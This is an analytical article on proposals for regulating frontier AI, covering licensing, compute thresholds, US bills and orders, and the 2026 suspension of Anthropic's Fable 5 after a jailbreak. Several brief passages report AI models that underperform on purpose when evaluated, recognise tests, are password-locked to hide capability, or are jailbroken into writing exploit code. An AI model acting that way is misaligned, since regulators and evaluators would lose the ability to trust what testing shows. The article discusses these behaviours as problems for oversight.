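# Unresolved proposals for regulating frontier AI

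## What frontier AI regulation is meant to do, and the choices it requires

Frontier AI regulation consists of laws and proposed laws that put special duties on the companies building the most capable general-purpose AI models, so that those models do not cause or enable a catastrophe. It covers a small part of AI and excludes systems such as film recommenders and banks' credit-scoring software, even though they might also do harm. The idea gained official backing in 2023, when governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England declared that particular safety risks arise at the frontier of the technology. Companies were managing those risks voluntarily then, and mostly still were at the end of 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that twelve companies published or updated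 safety plans in 2025 and that only a few jurisdictions had begun to make such practices compulsory.

### What a frontier model is

Developers train a foundation model on a broad collection of text, code and images, and can then adapt it to many tasks. A frontier model is a general-purpose foundation model at or near the limit of current capability. To give courts a definition they can apply, laws usually specify an amount of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model.

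The word "frontier" has two meanings. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, an early and much-cited white paper, defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. The word "could" matters because many of the precautions they wanted would apply before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous. Toner and Fist (2023), in *Regulating the AI Frontier*, which drew on a series of expert workshops, distinguished this definition from the everyday meaning, which is the most advanced models at the moment. A law that used the everyday meaning would stop covering a potentially dangerous model once newer ones overtook it, even though it was no safer than before, while a law based on danger would still cover it when it was years behind the best. Toner and Fist preferred the everyday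 meaning because they thought governments should first find out what the newest models can do.

Some of the white paper's authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, which such rules would bind. Three of the paper's authors, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, conceded in a short summary, also titled *Frontier AI Regulation*, that readers would suspect a bias towards industry, and called the suspicion healthy.

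### From training to release, and where a rule could apply

A developer starts by gathering and filtering a huge body of data. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from this data over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, which needs less computing power but more human labour, the developer rewards good outputs, penalises bad ones and teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Along the way, the developer runs evaluations, which test what the model can do, including dangerous things. The developer then builds the model into a product with filters, web access and other tools, and deploys it internally for its own staff or externally. The company may give outsiders access only through its servers, or it may publish the weights, the learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour. Anyone can run or modify a model released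 this way, called an open-weight model, and the release cannot be undone.

A law could apply at almost any of these points. It could restrict the training data, require notice or permission before a large training run, demand tests before release, or oblige the developer to monitor the model afterwards. For frontier models, waiting until the public gets access would be rather late. Leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A model can also be stolen before release. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for government approval of frontier models, points out that a model's weights amount to a single computer file. Anyone who copies that file gets the trained model without paying the hundreds of millions of dollars it cost to train.

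At release, it is also too early to know everything a model can do. Users have made existing models markedly better by fine-tuning them (training them further on specialised data), connecting them to a search engine or a calculator, and even asking them to reason step by step. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted rules during development, at deployment and afterwards. A developer can also lose control of a model quickly. In one of their examples, Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its language model LLaMA in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on several websites.

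### The harms in view

The main risks that recur across the proposals are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The concern about weapons is that a model could guide a novice through work that used to require an expert. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule this out, though it is still hard to judge how much the need for materials and equipment limits novices. The evidence on cyberattacks is stronger. Criminals and state-linked groups already use general-purpose models, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Defenders can use the same capability to find vulnerabilities before attackers do, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open whether attackers or defenders benefit more.

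Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Based on evidence published before December 2025, that review judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. Toner and Fist acknowledged a great deal of disagreement about when, or whether, such extreme risks would arrive.

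Recent American laws and bills call these dangers catastrophic risks. The wording varies, but the term roughly means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The single-incident condition excludes many harms. For example, a model that gave slightly bad medical advice to millions of people might injure far more than 50 of them and still fall outside the definition.

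Discrimination and fraud call for a different kind of law, and much of it already exists. A lender who rejects applicants because of their race breaks American anti-discrimination law whether a clerk or a model made the decision. A swindler who uses a cloned voice commits fraud, just as one who imitated the voice would. There is usually a wrongdoer whom a court can reach and a victim who can complain. These harms also don't depend on the newest models. Toner and Fist warned that a government that looked only at the frontier would neglect algorithmic discrimination, disinformation and job losses.

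Building a biological weapon is a crime, but the criminal may be a terrorist or a hostile state that no regulator can reach, and punishment after a mass killing repairs very little. So the proposals focus on the company that made the model. Existing negligence law may give that company some reason to take care. How much is unclear, because it is hard to trace a harm to one design choice, and because the developer, the firm that built the application and the user may all share responsibility.

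### Rules before harm and rules after it

Lawyers call a rule ex ante if it applies before harm occurs and ex post if it applies afterwards. Short of a ban, the strictest ex ante rule is a licence, which bars a company from training or releasing a covered model until a public body approves. Registration is less strict because the developer only has to tell the government about the model. Some laws require the developer to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, its own written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. Under an audit duty, an outside body checks the developer's claims. A moratorium temporarily halts some kind of development, and an international limit restricts development by agreement between states.

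Liability, the main ex post instrument, requires a developer to pay damages to those its model has harmed, though insurance may cover part of the damages. Incident reporting requires a developer to notify the authorities when something has gone wrong. An emergency order lets an official halt a model's training or use once a danger is discovered. A duty of care, which requires a developer to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, falls between ex ante and ex post regulation, because it applies from the start but a court may not specify what it required until after an accident. Liability also influences a company before any harm occurs if the company expects to be sued.

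### Five choices in every design

Whichever instrument a government prefers, whoever drafts the law has to answer the same questions:

1. Which developers and models does it cover?
2. What standard must they meet?
3. Who checks?
4. At what point in a model's life does the duty apply?
5. What happens when a developer breaks the rule?

High training costs make it easier to decide whom to regulate. The cost of training a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020 and is now hundreds of millions of dollars, so a law can cover frontier AI by regulating a handful of rich companies. Compute thresholds are the usual way to identify these companies.

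The standard is harder to set. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) includes risk assessments and specified safety and security measures among the duties a law might impose. A precise rule ("pass this test") is simple to enforce, but whoever writes it must know which test to require. An open rule ("take reasonable care") still applies when the technology changes, but developers have to guess what it requires or judge their own conduct.

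It therefore matters who checks the model. The developer starts with most of the information, including what data it used, what went wrong during training and how the model did on internal tests. *Certified Safe* cites Volkswagen as a warning. The company fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that cut emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. An AI developer might have subtler ways to cheat. Researchers have shown that a model can be locked with a kind of password, so that it imitates a weaker model until someone supplies the password.

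A law can provide for fines, damages or the withdrawal of permission if it is breached. These penalties can deter future releases of open-weight models, but they cannot recover weights that have already been published.

The answers also depend on one another. In 2023 Toner and Fist thought it was too early for licences, prescribed tests or mandatory safeguards. They argued that risk management for frontier models was immature, that agencies lacked the capacity to supervise it, and that a heavy burden would tempt developers to build systems that fell outside the law. They thought a register of large models was feasible immediately, because developers would have to provide information but no one would have to agree on how safe is safe enough.

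### Why the rules for aircraft and medicines do not simply transfer

Supporters of stricter rules often point to aircraft and medicines, which a company cannot sell in the United States until a regulator has approved them. For a new airliner, the manufacturer and the Federal Aviation Administration work out a programme of ground and flight tests to show that the design is airworthy. For a new drug, the company studies toxicity and dosage, then runs trials in several phases with thousands of patients. Experts at the Food and Drug Administration then take six to ten months to review the results. People broadly agree about what such tests mean, for example that a wing passes if it bears the required load.

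In 2023, Toner and Fist called it premature to write tests for frontier AI into law because there was no agreed set, and later research has not produced one. Mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurance that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. Some of the difficulty has no parallel in engineering. Models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, and in experiments some have underperformed when evaluated. Researchers have also bypassed a model's safety training just by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

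The older industries also have a record of failures to learn from. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. The product contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Aviation now learns with less harm, because the industry tracks the many small failures that kill nobody, and aircraft designs are standard enough that a lesson from one helps the rest. AI has little such tracking or standardization, and incident reporting is too limited to show how well the companies' present precautions work.

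The comparison with aircraft is still partly useful. *Certified Safe* argues that AI development follows much the same sequence as aircraft development, from design through costly production to a prototype that engineers can test, then release and monitoring, so a regulator could place its checkpoints at similar moments. That seems right about the procedure, but it does not establish which requirements a model should have to meet at each checkpoint. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that writing a full list of requirements, and showing that a model meets them, would both take significant further work.

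### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting for a record of failures can make a technology harder to regulate. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a government can still steer a technology but knows too little about its effects to choose a direction. By the time the harms are clear, businesses and users have an interest in keeping the technology as it is. Cars are a familiar example. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, notes that countries had millions of polluting cars on the road before they began to clean them up. Chesterman (2023) applied Collingridge's work to AI and concluded that the real question about an emerging technology is when to regulate it. Timing is especially difficult with AI because the best systems improve from month to month, while a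 major law usually takes years. People disagree about how much evidence a government should wait for.

The dilemma is only a tendency. Cars did become cleaner, and the *UCLA Law Review* article finds that rich democracies have managed many technological risks well over the past forty years. Often the technology was new but did harm in a familiar way. In nuclear power and aviation, competent organisations running standardised systems could build precaution into the equipment and the daily routine. Frontier AI shares one of these advantages, since few companies develop it. But the article places diffuse and weakly defined capabilities among the hardest risks to manage, and a general-purpose model's capabilities fit that description. Catching up later also works only if the damage is gradual enough to reverse, as it partly was with exhaust fumes. Regulators could not catch up in this way if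 an open-weight model turned out to help people make a pathogen.

A government can ease the dilemma by starting with rules that produce evidence. By the end of 2025, China, the European Union and the United States had all begun to introduce such rules, including safety evaluations, disclosure duties, whistleblower protections and incident reporting. These measures place a relatively light burden on developers and can inform stricter rules later. But a regulator who learns from a report that a model is dangerous still needs the legal power to act.

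## Government approval before a model is trained or released

Under a licensing system, officials who are worried about a model can withhold permission to train or release it without first finding a law that the company has broken. Banking and power generation also require licences in some form. Anderljung and colleagues considered how licences might work for frontier models, and raised many of the difficulties themselves.

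### How a licence would work

The developer would start by applying either for permission for one activity, such as training a particular model, or for authorisation as a company, as a bank does. When a developer applies to train a model, there is no model to examine yet, so the regulator would have to judge the company instead. It would consider whether the company's security would prevent theft of the model's weights, whether the company keeps a register of risks and incidents, and whether it has assessed the risks of the planned training run. Training can take months and developers commonly save copies of the model along the way, so the regulator could also ask for tests on a partly trained model.

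A developer applying to release a model would base its application on evidence from the finished model. Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to find out what dangerous things a model can do and how reliably it does what its developer and users intend. Outside experts would run their own tests, with enough time and access to avoid giving false assurance. A capability would count as dangerous only if access to the model significantly increased the risk compared with what people could do without it. For example, a model that repeats weapon instructions that are already easy to find would add little risk.

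The decision need not be a plain yes or no. The paper's proposed safety standards sort models into four groups, and a licensing authority could do the same:

- If a severe risk is extremely unlikely, the developer can release the model without special restrictions.
- If the tests are inconclusive, the developer can release it but must keep the weights from high-risk parties and watch closely for new dangers, perhaps for 12 months.
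- If a model has both safe uses and severely dangerous ones, the developer must add safeguards, such as identity checks on customers or limits on fine-tuning. The paper's example is an assistant that can help to design vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would escape them.
- If nobody can reduce a severe risk with enough confidence, the developer must not release the model and should consider deleting it.

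The licence would last only while the developer met its conditions. If users discovered a new capability after release, the developer would have to reassess the model and perhaps tighten the safeguards. A regulator could revoke the licence of a company that refused, as financial supervisors already can with banks.

Anderljung and colleagues thought that only the highest-risk activities warranted licensing, and only where other kinds of regulation looked inadequate. They worried that licences for the models of 2023 would burden developers more than the danger justified, and suggested that governments begin with standards and disclosure. Their paper also quotes a firmer supporter of licensing, Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, who wanted a regime under which nobody could freely share models above a certain size and capability. It cites two American opinion polls, in which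 52% and 70% of respondents supported some kind of prior approval.

### Objections to licensing

A regulator cannot sensibly refuse a licence without a test it trusts, and there is no agreed test of whether a frontier model is safe. Even a fairly good test could lead a regulator to block more safe models than dangerous ones. Suppose developers apply to release 100 models, five of them dangerous, and the test correctly classifies 90% of the dangerous models and 90% of the safe ones. On average, the regulator would block 4.5 of the five dangerous models and 9.5 of the 95 safe ones. Roughly two-thirds of the 14 or so blocked models would be safe, and the regulator would still approve one dangerous model in ten.

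The share of blocked models that are actually dangerous depends heavily on how common dangerous models are. If only one model in 100 were dangerous, the same test would block about 11, and on average fewer than one of those would be dangerous. If half were dangerous, it would block 50, about 45 of them correctly. This is a good argument for reserving licences for the riskiest models, as Anderljung and colleagues wanted.

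The regulator could also give the 14 blocked models a second, independent test of the same accuracy and release any that passed. It would then hold back only about one safe model, but the average number of dangerous models released would nearly double, from 0.5 to 0.95. Whether this is better depends on how much worse a catastrophe caused by a dangerous model would be than a delay to a harmless one. The example also assumes that models behave the same under test as in use. If some behaved better under test, the miss rate would be above 10%.

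Anderljung and colleagues replied that governments should invest in standards and evaluation methods first and keep updating them. This mostly concedes the objection to licences for releasing a model, at least until the tests improve. The objection applies less to licences for training, since inspectors can check a company's defences against theft without knowing how to measure a model's safety.

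Another worry is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. Licensing makes capture especially valuable to a company because the agency decides who may compete. A large developer can afford a compliance department, and might welcome a rule that a smaller rival could not afford to follow. Anderljung and colleagues accepted that regulation can strengthen incumbents. Their proposed remedies included bringing many interest groups into rule-making, relying on independent experts, making officials wait before they take jobs in the industry, and subsidising small companies' compliance costs. Requiring licences only for the most expensive models would also exempt most start-ups, but not a newcomer trying to catch up with the leaders.

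These remedies won't do much if the agency lacks people who understand the models. Officials would then depend on the companies for information, which can itself lead to capture. The paper proposes recruiting and training experts. It mentions TechCongress, a programme that places computer scientists with American legislators, but describes it as unlikely to be enough.

A licence to release also doesn't cover a model that stays inside the company, even though the developer may profit from what it produces without selling access. Anderljung and colleagues therefore suggested that developers might also need a licence to train. There are precedents for this. An experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone tests it, and most American laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and submit to inspections. The drawback is that officials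 would be supervising research, including research on making models more reliable. Anderljung and colleagues warned that burdening such work could worsen the problem regulation was supposed to solve.

### A bill with compulsory tests and no pass mark

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would require developers of AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and, on request, hand over code, training data, weights and details of the training. Anyone who released such a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, or $365 million over a year, which is comparable to the cost of training a leading model.

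But the bill would not let the Secretary of Energy forbid a release because of bad test results. The department would test a system, partly by having skilled attackers try to break its safeguards, and give the developer a formal report on the risks. The developer would comply by taking part in the testing and supplying what the department asks for. A company could in principle release a model the day after receiving an alarming report.

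The bill treats licensing only as a possible next step. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, including licensing requirements based on the test results. The Secretary would update the plan every year, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a post on a security blog, noted that the bill gives the department no power to regulate developers, but called it a de facto regulatory scheme that was certain to become an active one. That outcome is not certain, because Congress would have to pass another law, but the sponsors were clearly preparing for one.

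With no agreed test available, it is reasonable for the bill to delay the choice of a licensing system until the government has collected evidence. The bill does less to secure expert staff, because it provides no new funding. It also only partly covers internal use. Its ban on release would not apply to a model that a company kept for its own staff, because the bill defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody. The duty to take part in testing seems to start earlier, when a developer takes steps to begin a training run. If so, the department could ask for the weights of a model that had never been released to the public.

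The programme would also collect data on a wide range of incidents, including a significant erosion of healthy labour markets. The bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario covers any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, which ordinary chatbots often do. Classified tests for all these incidents would be hard to design and harder to interpret. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and the bill tracker LegisLetter's page *S. 2938* showed no further action as of June 2026.

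### Thirty days' access, by invitation

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 lets officials request early access to models but gives them no power to refuse a release. Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects" of it. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that the change followed calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. The May draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The signed order allows 30. Critics of licensing fear that companies will use this kind of influence to shut out rivals, but here the industry used it to loosen a rule.

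The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary arrangement for government access to models before release. The agencies were to develop classified tests of what models can do in cyberattack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency would use these tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and to work with officials to select those partners. This access period may end well before the model's public release.

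Only a model's cyber capabilities determine whether the order covers it. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was unremarkable at hacking would not be covered. The order also disclaims any authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Even so, the law firm Skadden wrote in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) that the voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a different law to force a model off the market.

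### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic, an American developer, released two versions of its newest model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, told the company by letter that it now needed a licence to give either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

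Lutnick's letter did not explain the security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic later gave a fuller account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. They used it to get Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic repeated the work with other models and reported that several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could write the same code.

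If that is right, the jailbreak did not reveal a dangerous capability in Anderljung and colleagues' sense, because access to Fable added little to what people could already do. The suspension would then resemble the wrongful blocking of a model in the invented example. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion and ran the comparison itself. The government's account is much less detailed. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that he attributed this kind of assessment to another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

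### The legal basis

To issue its directive, the Commerce Department had to treat the use of a chatbot as an export. It relied on an "is informed" letter, which it can use to tell a company privately that certain exports need a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductors and chip-making equipment bound for China, usually naming the buyers. A letter covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented.

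The department cited two provisions. One, in the export regulations, covers goods and technology that might reach military-intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The first is a strange basis for a worldwide rule that did not distinguish Canadian civilians from Russian intelligence officers. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members from both parties asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the section of the Act containing the second provision requires.

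A more basic problem with both was that using Fable may not have involved an export. A Fable user sends a question over the internet and receives an answer, but never gets the weights or the source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, cites three advisory opinions in which the bureau had said that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress is considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power.

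The department could answer that access may gradually give away the technology, because a foreign laboratory can ask a model a vast number of questions and train its own system on the replies, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. With effort, engineers can also reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from its machine-readable version, yet the export rules do not treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's statutory powers.

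Export law also divided users by nationality, which was the wrong criterion for this danger. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while a British hospital's security team lost access.

### How the suspension ended

Negotiation ended the suspension. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos again. He wrote in a letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. The company also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The new classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account,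 agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, so it is unclear why the old ones had not been good enough.

Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for testing. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. He said the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Fable returned to general use on 1 July, nearly three weeks after the suspension.

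These promises resemble the conditions of a licence, but Anthropic had no published standard to meet. The House members had asked in their letter what criteria the department would use to restore access, and who would decide. Kessler said in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none. Under the export rules, the State, Defense and Energy departments review a company's licence application, but the bureau does not need their formal agreement to impose the licence requirement.

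The secrecy also made it hard to judge the government's motives. The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and some observers suspected that the administration was singling out the company. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns about Fable with the White House before the letter went out. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this, but said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". A licensing agency might face the same pressures, but if it had to publish its reasons, outsiders could at least compare them with its treatment of other developers.

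The export-control route did let the government act quickly, three days after the release. If the jailbreak had exposed a serious new capability, even a short hearing might have taken too long. A statute could also allow quick action, as the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, attempts to do through emergency orders. Anthropic itself supports a power to block unsafe releases if the process is statutory, transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

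The suspension has pressured developers to use the voluntary route. On 26 June another AI company announced that it had shown its new models to the government and, at the government's request, was releasing them first to a small group of partners. At the July hearing Representative Ami Bera asked whether officials could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not. Taking part is still voluntary under the order, but no published rule sets out what might lead to another letter if a developer declines.

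## Who is covered: compute thresholds and their alternatives

Lutnick's letter applied to two named models. A statute has to describe in advance the models it covers, including ones nobody has built yet, and most legislators have done this using the number of arithmetic operations in training. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its developer takes on extra duties. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, set a threshold ten times higher, 10^26, for reporting to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but American legislators kept the number in California's SB 53 and in Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill.

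### Why legislators chose training compute

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend compute thresholds by pointing to scaling laws, the regular way a model's prediction errors shrink as developers train it with more compute. Models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it, or if many people rely on it and it fails. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is only a rough guide to capability and a rougher one to risk.

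The main advantage of compute over otherwise better measures is that a developer can estimate it before training starts, because it has to arrange for chips in advance. Developers can test capabilities only once they have a model, and can count users only after release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, points out that a law can hardly require a developer to govern its training data in a certain way if the developer learns only after release that the law applies to it.

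Compute also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip made for AI work, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. To reach 10^26 operations, a developer would have to run about 53,000 of them for ten weeks, and in practice more, because chips rarely run at full speed. Newer chips are faster, but a run of this size is still very expensive. A threshold at that level therefore excludes university laboratories and most start-ups, and none of them has to prove that it is small.

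### Working out a model's training compute

For an ordinary language model, a rule of thumb gives the number of operations in pre-training:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in its training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on each token. Running the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

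Leading models used roughly 15 trillion tokens of training data, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025). Training a model with 70 billion parameters on that much data takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below both the EU and California thresholds. With 400 billion parameters, the figure is 3.6 × 10^25, so the EU's rules for systemic risk apply and California's do not. With the same amount of data, a model crosses the EU threshold at about 111 billion parameters and the California threshold at about 1.1 trillion.

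A model's design can greatly change its estimated training compute. Sparse models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction goes into the formula. A sparse model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion per token would need about 4.5 × 10^24 operations on the same data. It would fall below both thresholds despite being more than twice the size of the 400-billion-parameter model.

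### Why GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5

The formula leaves out post-training, and for a long time this hardly mattered. Heim and Koessler recommended counting pre-training alone, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total. The EU Act's preamble also includes compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI trained it with much heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that a developer using the new methods could cut pre-training about tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch's example, a company that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get an equally good model by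 spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. A regulator who looked only at compute would consider the second model far less worrying than the first.

Something like this seems to have happened at OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it was better at many useful tasks such as coding. Training compute had previously grown about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT generation. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have used about 10^27 operations if that trend had continued. The exact numbers are uncertain, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

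GPT-5 was an extreme case of a wider pattern. Epoch AI also found that most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at around 2 × 10^25 operations. If those are about right, most of these models used less than 6 × 10^25. Europe's threshold would have covered them, but a threshold of 10^26 would not, even though most people considered them frontier models.

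This dip may be temporary. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match it within eight months, and further increases would then noticeably raise total training compute. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

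Outsiders have had little data to check that forecast against. In July 2026, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of still belonged to Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI had released a year earlier. That run used about 5 × 10^26 operations. At Epoch AI's estimated growth rate of five times a year, the largest run by then should have used around 2.5 × 10^27. Companies may have scaled up more slowly than before or disclosed less. Developers know their own figures, but it is awkward that the public can't tell which models a law applies to.

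If growth resumes, the 10^26 threshold will go from too high to too low. The first model Epoch AI estimated to be above it was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Extrapolation suggests that about 30 notable models would be above it by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Many of those would be well behind the frontier, and a small agency would have to decide which deserved its attention.

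### Other ways to end up under the line

A model can also improve after training, without any change to its parameters, if it uses more computation on each question to reason for longer or to produce many answers and pick the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers immediately might take only 10^24 in one that uses more computation per question. These figures are illustrative, but the effect is well established. Neither the EU Act's threshold nor the one in Biden's order counted this computation. Counting it would be difficult because the total depends on how many customers a model has and what they ask, so a popular homework assistant would soon use more than a secret hacking tool.

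Companies use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own models, as well as to copy a rival's, as described in the last section. Suppose a company trains a large model with 2 × 10^26 operations and distils it into a small one with 5 × 10^24. The small model falls below both thresholds on its own, but exceeds both if the compute used to train the large model is included. The EU Act's preamble counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, but this is much less compute than it takes to train the model that generates the data.

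Similar questions come up throughout a training run. Runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, so a law has to settle whether the repeated work counts twice. It also has to settle whether to count the computation developers spend on techniques that turn out to be useless. Two states could adopt the same threshold but answer these questions differently, so a model might be covered in one and not in the other.

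Developers also find ways to get more capability out of the same compute. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available in less than a year, in models that run on a personal computer. This is a reason to lower the threshold over time, if the aim is to catch every model above a certain level of danger. But compute also gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold catches more small companies each year, which is a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler acknowledge both pressures and don't think it's obvious which way the threshold should move. In the EU, Erben and colleagues have proposed raising it to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically.

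Finally, regulators mostly have to rely on developers to report how much compute they used. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and Britain had all relied on self-reported figures and had no independent technical way to check them. Cloud companies' billing records would help, because they show how many chips a customer used and for how long. But each provider's records would show only part of a run split between providers, and they would not cover a run in the developer's own data centre.

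Toner and Fist compare the temptation to evade a compute threshold to one in banking. American banks have to report transactions above $10,000, so some customers break a large payment into several smaller ones. An AI developer would have subtler options, such as describing part of a training run as an experiment. Bommasani and colleagues cite a New York AI law that let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, and there was widespread "null compliance". This problem would be worse under a treaty that used compute as a hard limit on development, since a state would gain more from cheating than a company gains by avoiding paperwork.

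Laws have failed before because they relied on a bad proxy. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article by the research institute LawAI, gives an example. In 1992 Congress, expecting digital tape recorders to become common in homes, required royalties on equipment for making digital copies of music. But the law's definition of a digital recording excluded anything stored on a computer's hard drive. When MP3 players arrived, a court held that one was not covered because it copied its music from a computer, and acknowledged that this would "effectively eviscerate" the Act.

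### The threshold as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of this criticism. LawAI's article itself defends the use of an imperfect proxy by comparing it to a speed limit. Some people drive safely at 60 miles an hour and others are dangerous at 50, but a limit of 55 is much easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to drive safely.

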